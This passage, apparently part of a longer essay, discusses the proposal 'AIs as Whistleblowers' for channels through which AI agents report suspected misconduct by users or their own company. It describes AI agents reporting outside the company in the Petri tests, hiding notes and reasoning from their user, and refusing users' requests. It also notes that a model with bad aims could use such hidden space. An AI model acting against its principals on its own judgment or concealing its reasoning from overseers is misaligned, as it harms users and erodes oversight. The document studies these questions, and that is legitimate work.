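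*AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes wording for an AI company's internal rules. The agent would weigh how likely and serious the misconduct is, whether it lacks context that only an employee has, whether it can look further without alerting the suspect, and how much time this would take from its task. It would also decide whether to tell its user, based mainly on whether the user is the suspect or might accidentally warn them.

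A useful report would include the files the agent relied on, the innocent explanations it considered and what it could not check, because a reviewer who receives only a summary will tend to repeat the agent's mistake. The operator could also plant known cases, some guilty and some innocent, to measure how often the agent reports each, which would supply the error rates missing from the fleet calculation. Having someone look for a common cause once similar reports reach a set number would catch the accounting template early.

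An internal channel is least useful when senior people are the suspects, which is also when models in the Petri tests were most likely to report outside the company. The operator can reduce this problem by naming a second recipient in advance, such as a board committee or an outside law firm. A regulator could also serve, though the company would then risk exposing confidential information over a false alert. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that companies are unlikely to adopt such channels voluntarily, since an agent that reports its own company's misconduct could cost the company money, and suggests that a law may have to require them. California already requires large AI developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report safety concerns, but that law doesn't cover reports made by software.

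The channel also creates a risk. To avoid warning a suspect, an agent would sometimes have to hide its notes and part of its reasoning from its user, and a model with bad aims could use the same hidden space. *AIs as Whistleblowers* therefore recommends that reviewers and monitoring software still have access to the notes and reasoning. It does not settle whether an agent should refuse a harmful request, which may reveal its suspicion, or carry it out and report it afterwards. Carrying out an irreversible request, such as one to destroy clinical data, would be hard to defend because the reviewer might read the report too late.

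An agent on Marcus's laptop has no compliance office to report to. Marcus is both the user and the person in charge, so he could ignore any recipient he chose for its reports, and a recipient imposed by the AI company would amount to surveillance of its customers. The agent should ask about the fee, refuse to send a figure it has reason to think is false, and rely on the lawyer and the bank statements to protect the investors.
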